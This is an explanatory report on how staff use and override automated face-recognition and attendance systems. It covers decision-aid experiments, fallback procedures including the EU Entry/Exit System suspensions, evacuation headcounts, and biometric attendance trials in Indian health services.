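A good algorithm's advice is mostly worth taking, so experiments with labels that are wrong half the time show little about how people would use it. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments with more realistic advice. People recruited online judged 84 pairs of faces without help and then another 84 with a system's answer on the screen. In half of the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person. The researchers based the answers on a real algorithm that got every pair right, and introduced errors to see whether people caught them. In the first four experiments, they put the errors on the pairs closest to the algorithm's threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail.

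| System's accuracy | What was different | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Same/different answer only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Similarity score added | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | People knew the accuracy | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | People did not know it | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 54.8% | People knew the accuracy | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| 54.8% | People did not know it | 76.0% | 75.0% |
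| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Errors on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Good advice improved people's accuracy by roughly seven to ten points, but in every case they would have scored higher by copying the system. In the first experiment, people with advice got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the system got two wrong. Even if they repeated both of its mistakes, their other 12 or so errors were on pairs where the system was right, so most of their errors came from trusting it too little.

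They also missed some of its errors. In that experiment, a wrong answer from the system lowered accuracy on the affected pairs by 5 points when the faces belonged to the same person and by 15 points when they belonged to different people. In the last experiment, one version of the system failed only on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly on their own. Accuracy on those pairs still fell, although Carragher and Hancock had expected people to catch these obvious errors and beat the system.

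The 54.8% system's advice was barely better than a coin toss, but it did no measurable harm, even when the researchers had said only that it was right on "most" trials. People seem to notice when a machine is bad, but they find it much harder to tell which of a good machine's answers are wrong.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) later repeated the main finding in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. They tested 129 people with a system that was 92.3% accurate, and people's average accuracy with its advice stayed below the system's own. According to Kokje and colleagues, people who trust automation more tend to gain more from such advice, which makes sense when most of it is right.

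But the result partly reflects how much better the machine was than the people. In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, 94 participants, nearly all living in Germany, judged pairs of photographs with advice from an older algorithm that was about 93% accurate on them. Forty participants were more accurate than the algorithm when they saw its answers but weren't told how accurate it was. Thirty beat it without advice, so the photographs must have been easier for people than those in Carragher and Hancock's study. Each person also saw only 48 pairs per condition, and the algorithm got three or four of them wrong, so one or two lucky answers could determine whether a participant beat it.

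A site can't assume that adding a human reviewer makes a good system safer. If staff must confirm every result, they have hundreds of chances a day to overrule a correct one. It is probably safer to send them only the cases where they have information the machine lacks, such as when a teacher knows a pupil's face from seeing it every day.

### When impostors are rare

People miss mismatched faces more often when mismatches are rare. In most face-matching experiments, half of the pairs show two different people, but at a workplace entrance the share may be one in several hundred or less. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when these made up half the trials, but nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Other researchers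 have found the same effect in professionals.

Mueller and colleagues then tested whether a machine's advice helps under these conditions. They chose 160 pairs of male faces to reflect London's ethnic mix, and only 16 pairs showed different men. Londoners rated each pair without help, from "definitely different" to "definitely same", and then rated it again after seeing a real algorithm's answer. The algorithm was right about every pair, and the researchers had told participants that it was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, and another 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

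Advice made both groups more accurate, by about the same amount. Nobody reached 100%, although anyone could have by copying the algorithm. People who saw only yes-or-no answers were more inclined than the other group to answer "match", and so were more likely to accept a false pair. This bias developed within the first quarter of the trials and appeared even in the ratings they made before seeing the advice for a pair. A long run of "match" answers had apparently changed how they judged the next face.

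Mueller and colleagues attribute the lean towards "match" to the yes-or-no format. But a third group of 111 people saw no advice, and their lean did not differ significantly from that of the yes-or-no group. The rarity of mismatches may therefore be enough to produce the lean, and the similarity scores may partly correct it. The comparison is imperfect because the third group had already rated the similarity of every pair before deciding.

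Most people at the desk where staff deal with refusals belong on the site, and because impostors are rare, staff can also miss them there. Howard and colleagues suggest that staff in such jobs may get used to explaining away the machine's refusals and overruling them. They are nearly always right to do so, but when the machine has caught an impostor, the habit lets that person in.

### Whether checking less is a mistake

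A receptionist has some reason to ignore a screen that is almost never wrong. Suppose one in 1,000 entries is a false match, a proper look at each entry takes ten seconds, and she catches 80% of the false matches she looks at. She would spend 12,500 seconds, or about three and a half hours, for each one she finds. That is worth her time if the system controls the door to a drug storeroom, but not if an error only makes the lunch count slightly wrong.

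The same reasoning applies to a guard who leans towards "match". To make as few errors as possible, a guard should require stronger evidence of a mismatch when mismatches are rare. Papesh and Goldinger's participants missed 25% of false pairs when half the pairs were false. If they also wrongly refused 25% of genuine pairs, and their impressions of similarity follow two normal curves of equal width, their *d′* is about 1.35. With the same ability, they could set their criterion in several ways for 1,000 pairs, 100 of them false.

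| Criterion | False pairs missed (of 100) | Genuine pairs refused (of 900) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, as at even odds | 25 | 225 | 250 |
| Lenient enough to miss half | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Fewest errors overall | 83 | 10 | 93 |

On these assumptions, people who missed half of the false pairs had become more willing to accept a pair as a match, but by less than the odds justified. Their high miss rate therefore doesn't prove that they were careless.

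The third row is the best choice only if both errors cost the same. In general, a person should answer "different" when the evidence favours a mismatch over a match by more than this ratio:

(chance of a match × cost of a wrong refusal) ÷ (chance of a mismatch × cost of a wrong admission)

When a tenth of the pairs are false and the two errors are equally serious, the ratio is 9. If a wrong admission is nine times as serious as a wrong refusal, the ratio falls to 1 and the neutral criterion becomes best, despite its 225 refusals. Staff can't work this out unless the site tells them how serious each error is. Otherwise they will probably judge by the complaints they hear, which come from the people they refuse.

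A missed error therefore doesn't show whether the checker was sensible or complacent. Someone who deliberately checks one entry in ten will miss at least 90% of the false matches. To tell the difference, a researcher has to calculate how much checking is justified, given the error rate, the consequences of a miss and the effort of checking, and compare that with how much people do, for example by tracking their eyes or counting how often they open a photograph. Changing the conditions would also help, because a sensible checker looks more often when the machine gets worse, when the stakes rise or when there is no other work to interrupt, while a complacent one changes little.

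*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) provides better evidence of complacency than a count of missed errors, because it measured checking directly. In the study, 24 people diagnosed faults in a simulated plant with an automated aid, and the researchers recorded how much information each person looked up before accepting the aid's diagnosis. Participants looked up less than they needed to verify the diagnosis, and those who checked least were the most likely to follow a wrong one.

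The face-matching studies are partial evidence against this, since people sensibly gave little weight to an inaccurate machine without being told to. But they had no other work to do, so the studies don't show how a busy guard would behave.

### Judging before seeing the answer

If a label moves a person's criterion, hiding the label until the person has decided might help. The experiments by Mueller and colleagues and by Hua and colleagues can't show whether it does, because all participants judged each pair alone first, with no comparison group that saw the advice straight away.

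The experiments show that judging a face before seeing the machine's answer doesn't fully solve the problem. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones whenever the system was wrong, so some people had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The faces had already disappeared from the screen, so they couldn't look again. A guard who can take a second look at the visitor might keep a correct answer more often. In Mueller and colleagues' experiment, the machine's earlier answers may have influenced even people's first judgements.

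Carragher and Hancock propose that future research look at a bigger change, in which the person and the machine judge independently and software takes a weighted average of their judgements. The person would no longer approve or reject the machine's answer. Earlier research they cite found that this "fusion" can be more accurate than either alone, but they did not test it themselves.

For example, a site could have the machine and the guard each score the match from 0 to 1, weight the machine's score by 0.7 and the guard's by 0.3, and accept anyone whose combined score is above 0.5. Suppose the machine gives a visitor 0.55, but the guard is fairly sure that she isn't the person in the photograph and gives her 0.1. The combined score is 0.7 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.415, so she has to show another document. If the machine had given her 0.9, the combined score would be 0.66 and she would go in.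 The guard's doubts matter most when the machine's score is near the middle of the scale, which prevents many of the mistaken overrulings in Carragher and Hancock's experiments.

The weakness is that the guard could not stop a lookalike with a very high score. Carragher and Hancock therefore say that staff still need a way to report glaring errors. The gain also depends on people and machines making different mistakes, and their mistakes overlap. On genuine pairs, human accuracy correlated with the algorithm's similarity score at 0.56, so pairs that the algorithm scored lower tended to be harder for people too.

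The machine's result is easy to hide from staff when they check a sample of entries after the rush. The software shows them the camera picture and the enrolment photograph, and displays the machine's result only after they enter "same" or "different". Hiding the result is harder at a help desk, where staff know that people come because the machine refused them. A site could send a few accepted people to the same desk, so that a visit no longer implies a refusal, but this delays people who would otherwise have gone straight through.

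### Practice, workload and rest

Practice helps only if it includes failures. Bahner and colleagues trained some participants with an automated aid that occasionally failed and others with one that always worked. Those who had seen it fail checked it more thoroughly afterwards, though still not always enough. Conversely, Fysh and Bindemann found that a round of faultless labels made people more likely to be misled by later errors. A vendor's demonstration in which the camera recognises everyone may therefore be worse preparation than no demonstration.

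Bahner and colleagues worked with a simulated plant, so it is only an inference that the same training would help people compare faces. Trying it takes little extra work, because a site that compares its enrolment photographs with one another before opening day, as suggested earlier, already has a list of pairs that the system confuses. Staff can practise on those pairs and learn both that the system fails and which colleagues it fails on.

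There is good evidence that reducing competing work limits complacency, since people in the 1993 flight simulation caught nearly every failure when they had nothing else to do. At an entrance that is busy for 20 minutes, this means that whoever watches the screen doesn't also handle the phone and the post during that time. A teacher can't hand off the class, but can give a one-minute headcount full attention. Reducing other work won't remove bias, because the labels still swayed Howard and colleagues' volunteers, who had no other work.

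Time pressure may also make staff rely more on the machine. Hua and colleagues showed each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, and the system's help improved people's answers most when they had the least time, which the team interpreted as greater reliance on the system. That reliance is useful when the system is right, but it means that hurried staff contribute less of their own judgement. An earlier version of the experiment with easier faces showed the same pattern, but the result was not statistically significant, so the effect may be small when the comparison is simple. A supervisor who asks staff to check faces faster because the queue is growing should expect them to agree with the machine more.

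Rotating staff between posts, which managers often recommend for dull work, may not keep them accurate at matching faces. Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015), whom Carragher and Hancock cite, reported that neither enforced rest nor switching desks maintained accuracy in a long face-matching task. People also become more likely to answer "same" as such a task goes on. A guard who moves from one screen to another is still doing the same task. Moving him to work that doesn't involve faces might help more, but no measured result here supports that recommendation. Staff comfort is a good enough reason to rotate, as long as the site doesn't count rotation as a safeguard.

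### Showing scores and accuracy figures

Vendors can display a similarity score beside "match", so that staff see when a result is close to the machine's threshold. Two research groups have measured the effect, and neither found that people were more accurate overall with a score than with a plain answer. In Carragher and Hancock's study, accuracy was a few points higher with the score than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

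Mueller and colleagues did find a benefit of showing scores that doesn't show up in total accuracy. People who saw scores changed their ratings more the further the score was from the threshold. For genuine pairs, the correlation between the score and the change was 0.68. People who saw only yes-or-no answers changed their ratings by about the same amount whatever the score, even on pairs where the algorithm was least certain. This benefit and the weaker lean towards "match" are reasons to show scores at a door where a wrong admission is the worse mistake. Mueller and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the threshold was always 0.5 and explained this beforehand. A raw score of 0.31 against a threshold of 0.3 would probably confuse a guard more than it helped.

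Scores won't help with lookalikes such as twins, because staff who have learned to relax at high numbers will relax at those too.

A site can also tell staff how accurate the system is. Carragher and Hancock found no difference between people who knew the accuracy and people who didn't. Kokje and colleagues led participants to believe that they were using three algorithms, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy, but all the advice came from the same one. The following results are the study's odds ratios converted into percentages for an average participant and an average pair.

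| Accuracy participants were told | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

Pairs that fooled the algorithm were probably harder for people too, so the advice may explain only part of the fall from 95% to 73%. But the three groups of trials used the same pairs in rotation, so the difference of six or seven points between the rows reflects what people had heard. A high figure made them less likely to catch an error. Overall accuracy hardly differed, because wrong advice was rare.

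Understating the figure would be dishonest, and staff who found out would have reason to doubt the next one. A site can instead leave the vendor's headline percentage off the screen and tell staff about actual errors. Leaving it off did not make participants do worse in this experiment. A guard who hears that the east door camera mistook two people for someone else last month, both wearing hoods, knows what to look for.

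## Returning a whole site to manual checks

A help desk that handles occasional refusals can't cope when the machine fails for everyone, so the site needs a fallback. Someone declares the fallback, and staff check people another way and record the results. Afterwards, they restart the machine and combine its records with their own, which is difficult because the two sets overlap in some places and leave gaps in others.

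### Declaring the fallback

The person who declares the fallback should be on site and on duty. This is usually the shift supervisor at the entrance, with a named deputy. At the site in the worked example, about 48 people arrive each minute, so ten minutes looking for a manager with the authority to decide would add about 480 people to the queue. The supervisor can declare the fallback without knowing why the machine has failed if the queue passes its limit or a busy door goes two minutes without a record.

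The supervisor tells staff which doors are switching to manual checks, notes the time and sets a time to review the decision. If only one door out of five has failed, closing it and sending people to the others is simpler than running paper and machine checks side by side.

At a secure door, the fallback must not make it easier to get in. An intruder could pull out a network cable or cover a camera, then hope that a hurried guard with a paper list will let them in. The guard should therefore ask for at least as much proof of identity as the automated system required, even if the queue grows.

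### Checking people and writing it down

The quickest manual check is often a roll call away from the entrance. If door staff need 15 seconds to find and tick each name on a list, checking 950 people takes nearly four hours of staff time, and finishing within 20 minutes takes 12 staff. If people go straight to their teams or classes, 38 team leaders or teachers can each call 25 names in about two minutes. They also know the faces, which a guard at the door mostly doesn't. This won't work where staff have to check people before letting them in, so a secure building or a border needs more staff or has to accept longer waits.

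Each paper entry needs the person's name and number, the time, whether they were arriving or leaving, how staff confirmed their identity, and the initials of the staff member who did so. Numbering the sheets makes it easy to notice a missing one. Staff should write times as people pass, not later from memory. They should record departures too, or the merged record will list people as still in the building after they have left.

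### Restarting the machine and merging the records

A reader that lights up again may still be failing to upload its records. Before automated check-in resumes, two or three staff should check in at each door, and someone should confirm that their records have reached the central database. The supervisor can then switch back at a quiet time and announce the exact time of the change, because switching during a rush will lead some people to check in twice and others not at all.

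Suppose the network fails when the central database holds 400 arrivals. The readers store another 60 scans before the supervisor switches to paper, and staff then write down 505 names. When the network returns, the readers upload their 60 records. The three totals add to 965, but team leaders counted 950 people. Staff match the records by employee number and find that 20 people both scanned a card and signed a sheet. That leaves 945 different people, so five entered without being recorded, probably during the changeover.

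The duplicates are easy to fix, because the site can keep the earlier of the two times. To find the five, someone has to compare the merged list with the team leaders' roll calls. Until then, the payroll office shouldn't treat a missing entry as an absence, because the site's records for that period are known to be incomplete. The site should label each entry that was typed in from paper, and keep the sheets in case somebody disputes one.

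### Fallback at the EU's borders

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) has detailed rules for most of these steps, and border officers have used them often. The system registers non-EU nationals on short stays each time they cross the external borders of 29 European countries. It records their faces and fingerprints and replaces passport stamps. It started on 12 October 2025 and has been fully operational since 10 April 2026, according to gov.pl's *Full implementation of the Entry/Exit System across Europe* (2026).

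Errors in this record can affect a traveller later in another country. If an officer in Greece fails to record a visitor's departure, an officer in France may later conclude that she overstayed the 90-day limit.

Article 21 of the system's founding regulation, 2017/2226, sets out fallback procedures for when it is technically impossible to enter data. Officers move from one fallback to the next as more of the equipment fails.

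| What has failed | Where officers keep the record | Face and fingerprints | Passport stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central database | In the national interface that links the country to it | Yes | No |
| The national interface too | In electronic storage at the border | Yes | No |
| Local electronic storage too | In a manual record | No, officers collect them at the next crossing | Yes |

At every step, officers still have to check the traveller, and they must enter the stored data in the central database as soon as they can. The system then labels these as fallback entries and shows which files lack biometric data. Countries must also keep local storage ready at all times for every crossing point. This is a sound design, because officers use paper only when they can't store anything electronically, and anyone who reads the record later can see that it came from a fallback.

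During manual checks, an officer who can't reach the database can't look up how many days a visitor has already spent in the area. In the past the officer could count the days from passport stamps, but a visitor who first came after the switch to digital records may have no stamps. Officers may also create a second file for someone who already has one, because they can't search for the first. Airlines and airports have separately asked the EU to prevent duplicate profiles.

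### Switching off part of the system to shorten a queue

Article 21 covers broken equipment, but border queues can also become unmanageable when the equipment works. *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) therefore let countries suspend the system at particular crossing points. During a partial suspension, officers record crossings without collecting facial images or fingerprints, and during a full suspension they record nothing in the system.

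| Period | What countries could suspend | Permitted reason | Longest suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2025 to 9 April 2026 | All of it, or biometrics only | Technical failure or excessive waits | No fixed limit, but as short as possible |
| 10 April to 6 September 2026 | Biometrics only | Excessive waits caused by exceptional traffic | 6 hours |
| From 7 September 2026 | Nothing under this regulation | None | None |

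The second period was originally 90 days. The regulation extended it automatically by 60 days if fewer than 80% of the files from the start-up period contained biometric data. Since the power lasted until 6 September, more than a fifth of those files presumably lacked biometric data.

Countries could suspend biometric registration without permission, which makes sense when thousands of people are waiting. They had to notify the European Commission and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the central database, within six hours of starting, and give the reason and expected duration. Commission spokesperson Markus Lammert explains in *EU says biometric registration can be temporarily suspended during peak travel pressure* (Pala, 2026) that national border authorities decided case by case.

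But the regulation doesn't define an "excessive" wait. One airport could suspend after 45 minutes and another after three hours, and both could claim to be following the rule. The regulation also sets no minimum gap between one six-hour suspension and the next. A site writing its own procedure should specify how long a wait justifies a suspension and how much time must pass between suspensions.

### When the stamp and the database disagree

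During the start-up period, officers stamped every passport as well as using the new system, so many travellers had two records. The 2025 regulation specified which record the authorities should rely on.

| What the authorities found | Which record counted |
|---|---|
| A stamp but no relevant data in the system | The stamp |
| Data in the system but no stamp | The system |
| A conflict, and the file contained biometric data | The system |
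| A conflict, and the file contained no biometric data | The authorities decided case by case |
| No stamp and no file | They could presume an unlawful stay, unless the traveller had credible evidence otherwise |

How a conflict was resolved depended on whether the file had biometric data, probably because a face or fingerprint ties a record to one person, while a file without biometrics may belong to someone with a similar name. In that case, a traveller could use a plane ticket or other proof to show when she had arrived or left.

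The regulation also protected people from gaps in the new records. Authorities could not take a decision against someone solely because the system had no record of an entry or exit. They also had to ignore the system's automatic list of overstayers and its calculation of how many days a visitor could still stay.

These rules expired on 9 April 2026, when the start-up period ended and the Article 21 ladder, which the regulation had put on hold, came into force. The incomplete records remain, and the authorities must take the gaps into account until April 2031.

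### The first year of the Entry/Exit System

Queues led some sites to pause the EES before its rollout was complete. Biometric Update's *EU countries allowed temporary suspension of EES after rollout complete in April* reports that Lisbon Airport suspended biometric checks for three months at the beginning of 2026 after seven-hour delays. The British port of Dover paused the rollout for car passengers. Airlines for Europe (A4E), a trade association, said before the April deadline that most airports were using partial and full suspensions at busy times, and that waits still regularly reached two hours.

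Full suspension ended when the system became fully operational. That day, according to A4E, passengers waited two to three hours at peak times, even though border authorities were using partial suspension extensively. One flight to the UK left without 51 passengers. Partial suspension dropped the fingerprints and face scan, but this evidently didn't save enough time, because officers still had to examine each passport and create a record.

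By 1 July the industry was warning, in ACI Europe's *Open Letter to President of The European Commission* (2026), of "severe operational consequences". Airlines, airports and the Port of Dover called for more freedom to suspend the system over the summer, but the Commission refused, according to EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*. The Commission acknowledged difficulties at around 20 crossing points, out of a total of 1,500 according to Biometric Update's *EU decides not to suspend the EES even as it admits difficulties*.

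A few days later, nine European governments also urged the EU to ease EES border checks, according to Euronews' *Nine European countries urge EU to ease EES border checks* (2026). The Commission still said the system had "broadly worked well" over the summer, Business Travel News Europe's *Travel groups urge EU to extend flexible EES rules until 2027* reported.

The power to suspend biometric checks expired on 6 September, but some countries apparently continued to suspend them. Biometric Update's *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* reports that France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Greece, Malta, Portugal and Switzerland received informal approval to do so, with no new deadline. The article names no official who gave the approval, and the Commission declined to comment. Which?'s *Entry/Exit System update* also describes the continued suspensions as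 reported but unconfirmed.

The firmest evidence comes from France, where the interior ministry confirmed a narrower exception. It said flexibility over the kiosks and tablets for registering travellers in advance would last until the end of the year. French ports and airports considered this equipment unstable, and ferry and air passengers had waited up to three hours because of it. The kiosks were meant to shorten the queue at the officer's desk, but a site that relies on such equipment also needs a fallback for when it fails.

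### Whether the power should be permanent

On 12 October, a year after the system started, A4E and the airport association ACI Europe published a six-point plan. Biometric Update's *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks* reports that they want the power to suspend biometric registration restored and made permanent. They said queues routinely exceeded two hours and could reach five at peak times.

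Travellers surveyed by the British travel association Abta reported much shorter waits. Half of those who had used the system waited less than 30 minutes, and 87% waited less than an hour. Both accounts may be true, because most people don't travel through the worst-affected airport at its busiest time. The survey suggests that a site rarely needs the power to return to manual checks, though waits can be much longer when it does, as the industry's figures show.

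The Commission has made three main arguments against suspension. The first is that it can create mismatched records. If a traveller enters where officers use the system and leaves where they don't, the database has no exit and may show an overstay. This objection is strong against full suspension but much weaker against the partial suspension the industry wants back, because officers still record both crossings.

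The second argument is security. Lammert said in July that the system's biometric identity checks had already helped identify more than 1,000 people who presented a security risk. The figure doesn't show how many officers would have caught from their passports alone. Still, queues are predictable, so someone travelling under a false name could choose a Saturday in August, when officers are likely to stop taking fingerprints. Regular suspensions are therefore riskier than their length suggests.

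Thirdly, the Commission says that many delays come from too few staff and too little space. One small holiday airport received 3,000 passengers within an hour and had four biometric booths. If every passenger had needed a booth for one minute, clearing the hall would have taken twelve and a half hours. Even if suspending biometrics had halved that time, the last passengers would have waited over six hours. The airport needed more booths and officers, or fewer planes landing at once.

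Suspension also postpones work. According to Lammert, it applies to the face and fingerprint data that officers collect on a traveller's first entry. Travellers who enter without giving this data will have to give it on a later crossing, perhaps in another busy week. Suspension should save less work as more regular visitors register, which is a reason to expect less need for it in a few years.

A narrow permanent power to suspend checks seems better than informal exceptions. It could cover only biometrics, with a six-hour limit, a defined maximum wait and a published list of suspensions. Under the expired rule, the Commission at least received a reason for each suspension within hours. If officials now tolerate suspensions without a legal basis, it is unclear who counts them or when they have to end.

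On 26 November, Tourism Manifesto, an alliance of more than 80 tourism organisations, asked the EU to allow suspensions again until the operational problems are solved. Diário de Notícias' *Turismo pede nova suspensão da recolha de dados biométricos nas fronteiras* lists A4E and ACI Europe among the signatories, so the request does not independently confirm their complaints. Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES* reports that the informal grace period continues at the crossings with the worst problems, but strict enforcement is expected from January 2027. Cudahy's (2026) *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* reports that the travel industry was still calling the waits unacceptable on 2 December.

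### When airline check-in failed at several airports

Late on Friday, 19 September 2025, a ransomware attack hit Collins Aerospace software that many airlines share at check-in desks and boarding gates. Staff at the affected airports, including Brussels, Berlin and London Heathrow, began checking in passengers and luggage by hand. The disruption lasted several days.

Brussels Airport asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the 276 departures planned for the following Monday because Collins could not yet supply a secure version of the software. This suggests that the airport expected to handle only about half its normal departures. The figure is at best a rough guide to the speed of manual check-in, since passengers with a mobile boarding pass and no bags to check could skip the desk.

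Cancelling flights brought the number of passengers down to what staff could handle. Border officers can't do this with people who have already landed, so they shorten the check instead. A school or workplace can stagger arrivals, for example by asking people who can work from home to come in after lunch.

The shared software also meant that several airports needed extra staff at the same time. A company whose offices all use one check-in supplier should not plan to borrow receptionists from another office during an outage, because that office will probably need them too. The company's fallback also shouldn't run on that supplier's servers.

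### What has to exist beforehand

Staff can't print a list from a system that is down, so the site needs a copy that doesn't depend on the network, either on paper or on a charged device. Someone has to keep it current. If two people join and two leave each working day, a week-old list includes about ten people who have left and lacks ten new employees. A roll call needs only names, numbers and teams, so the list needn't include face templates or home addresses. Staff should lock the list away and destroy the old copy when they print a new one.

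The site also needs trained staff present whenever the manual procedure might be used. If the only trained supervisor starts at nine, the fallback won't work at eight. Team leaders and teachers need a blank roll sheet and a place to send it, and supply teachers need to know on their first day where to find the sheet and where to send it.

The site needs room for the queue. If it has six staff checking names instead of the 12 it needs, they process 24 people a minute while 48 arrive, and about 470 are waiting after 20 minutes. At two people per square metre, they take up roughly 235 square metres, nearly the area of a tennis court. The queue mustn't block a fire exit or spill into a road. At European airports, some passengers have had to stay on their aircraft until there was space in the terminal, according to the Tourism Manifesto letter.

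Countries can also move work away from the border by letting travellers register in advance. But more than a year after the system started, only two countries had launched the app for this, according to Rzeczpospolita.

A drill shows whether the plan works. The first can take place on a quiet day, but a later one should cover the morning rush, because a procedure that handles 50 people may fail with 950. Staff should count how many people they process per minute, then merge the paper sheets with the electronic record as they would after a real failure. The machine can keep recording during the drill so that staff can compare the two lists and see who is missing from each. The drill should also include the switch back to the machine, since that is when duplicates and gaps arise.

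### Counting people after an evacuation

In a fire, staff have a few minutes to find out who may still be inside. The electronic list may be out of reach on a server or reception computer in the burning building, or behind a login that only one absent manager knows, and nobody should go back inside for it.

The system can send wardens a copy of the attendance record at regular intervals. If it sends one every 15 minutes and the alarm sounds just before the next, the wardens' copy may lack the last 15 minutes of arrivals. During the rush in the worked example, that is about 700 people. Sending a copy when the alarm sounds is better, provided the network stays up long enough to deliver it. Wardens still need printed team lists in case it doesn't.

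Even a fresh copy of the list can be wrong. Suppose 950 people arrived that day and the system failed to record 28 of them. By the afternoon, 60 of the recorded people have gone home, but the system has registered only 45 of those departures. The list then has 877 names, but 890 people are in the building.

| | On the list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| In the building | 862 | 28 |
| Gone home | 15 | 45 |

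If everyone gets out, wardens count 890 people at the assembly point, 13 more than are on the list, yet 15 names go unanswered. If one of the 28 unlisted people is trapped, wardens count 889, which is still more than the number on the list, and nobody calls the missing person's name. A headcount that matches or exceeds the list therefore doesn't show that the building is empty.

Wardens can better establish who is missing by combining three sources. Team leaders call the names on their printed lists and ask who was at work but isn't at the assembly point, which can reveal someone the machine never recorded. Wardens who checked rooms on their way out report which ones they found empty and which they couldn't reach. Visitors belong to no team, so reception staff bring the visitors' book and hosts account for their guests.

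People will also gather in the wrong place. If a site has two assembly points, some people missing from one will be safe at the other, so wardens need radios or runners to compare lists. One person should then tell the fire brigade who is still unaccounted for, where colleagues last saw them, and which parts of the building nobody has checked. That person should call them unaccounted for rather than trapped, because some of them may have gone home early. Colleagues can phone them, but the brigade shouldn't have to wait for the answers.

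## Recording, limiting and testing overrides

Staff who can correct the machine's mistakes can also excuse people who stayed away. If they excuse too many absences, the attendance system stops having any effect. Two trials in India's public health service measured how this can happen.

### How exemptions undid a system in Rajasthan

Village health posts in Rajasthan's Udaipur district were closed 56% of the time in 2003, mostly because the nurse had not come to work. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes a remedy that Seva Mandir, a local charity, tried with the district health administration. Nurses had to stamp the date and time in a register three times a day, using a locked, password-protected machine. From February 2006, a nurse who missed more than half of her monitored days in a month was to lose pay for each absence, and after a second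 such month she would be suspended. In the larger of the trial's two experiments, nurses at 33 randomly chosen posts were monitored on Mondays, and 39 other posts served as controls.

The rules allowed two exceptions. A nurse with official work elsewhere could claim an "exempt day", which counted as attendance if her supervisors accepted it. A nurse whose machine broke did not have to stamp until she had a working one.

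Field officers made unannounced visits to see who was really there.

| Period | Monitored nurses present on Mondays | Control nurses present on Mondays |
|---|---|---|
| May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |

The paper reports the early difference as statistically significant at the 5% level, but the standard error in its results puts the difference just short of that threshold. The early effect is clearer when the researchers include all days of the week. By July 2007, only about 25% of the monitored nurses were present on Mondays.

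The official records did not show this as absence. In February 2006, in the trial's other experiment, exempt days made up about 17% of monitored days and days with machine problems about 3%. Both shares grew as attendance fell, so recorded absence stayed level and few nurses lost pay. Some machines looked as if they had been thrown at a wall. A nurse could also delay a replacement by staying away from her post, because the charity's staff had to hand it to her there.

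Nurses needed their supervisors' cooperation to get exempt days. The number of official meetings had not risen, but nurses reported more surveys and immunisation work in the field, where nobody could check on them. The district's chief medical officer received graphs showing the increase. Banerjee and colleagues think that health officials were under pressure from the nurses and found it easier to make the penalties harmless than to ask for them to be abolished. They could not confirm this directly, because the supervisors would not share their lists of exempt days.

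J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, concludes that supervisors quickly undermine such incentives if they have any discretion. This goes further than the evidence, because the trial did not compare supervisors with and without discretion. Without exemptions, nurses would have lost pay for attending real meetings.

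### Fingerprints in Karnataka's health centres

Dhaliwal and Hanna (2017), in *The devil is in the details*, studied a larger programme, which Karnataka's government designed itself. The state put fingerprint readers in 140 of 322 health centres, chosen at random, and planned to deduct unexplained absences from staff leave. Over seven rounds of surprise visits, medical staff were present 37% of the time in the control centres and 5.5 percentage points more often in the centres with readers. Nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians accounted for the gain, while doctors' attendance showed no clear change.

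This time the state capped exemptions at five days a month for doctors, two for nurses and three for other staff. The doctor in charge approved these, including his or her own. Requests above the cap went to a sub-district health officer. The state repeatedly told these officers to approve such requests only rarely, but they approved almost all of them. They had little to gain by refusing, because many posts for doctors were vacant and deducting leave required letters between several departments. The state almost never deducted leave and eventually ended the programme.

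Strict enforcement would have punished many people who were at work. In 43% of cases where a visitor found a staff member present, the reader recorded no fingerprint from that person all day. Some had probably not bothered to scan, but the reader and the phone that sent its data were both working on only 66% of visits. Karnataka therefore needed a way to correct the machine's record, even though supervisors misused the existing method.

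Medical Dialogues' *Karnataka to link Govt doctors' salaries to facial recognition attendance* describes a later plan to track attendance using face recognition and hospital boundaries. Better equipment may reduce the false absences, but officials will still have to decide whether to dock the pay of a doctor they can't replace.

A biometric system can remain effective even when it allows exemptions. *Biometric Tracking, Healthcare Provision, and Data Quality*, an experiment in tuberculosis care, found that tracking reduced forgery of patient records and that its effects lasted. Patients at centres with the equipment were also 25% less likely to interrupt treatment.

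Both attendance trials relied on surprise visits, which most sites never use. In Nuh, officials told Panigrahi that teacher attendance rose from around 50% to 66% within six months of installing face recognition. Without surprise visits or a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from teachers turning up more often and how much from teachers starting to use the devices.

### Limits on manual edits in US home care

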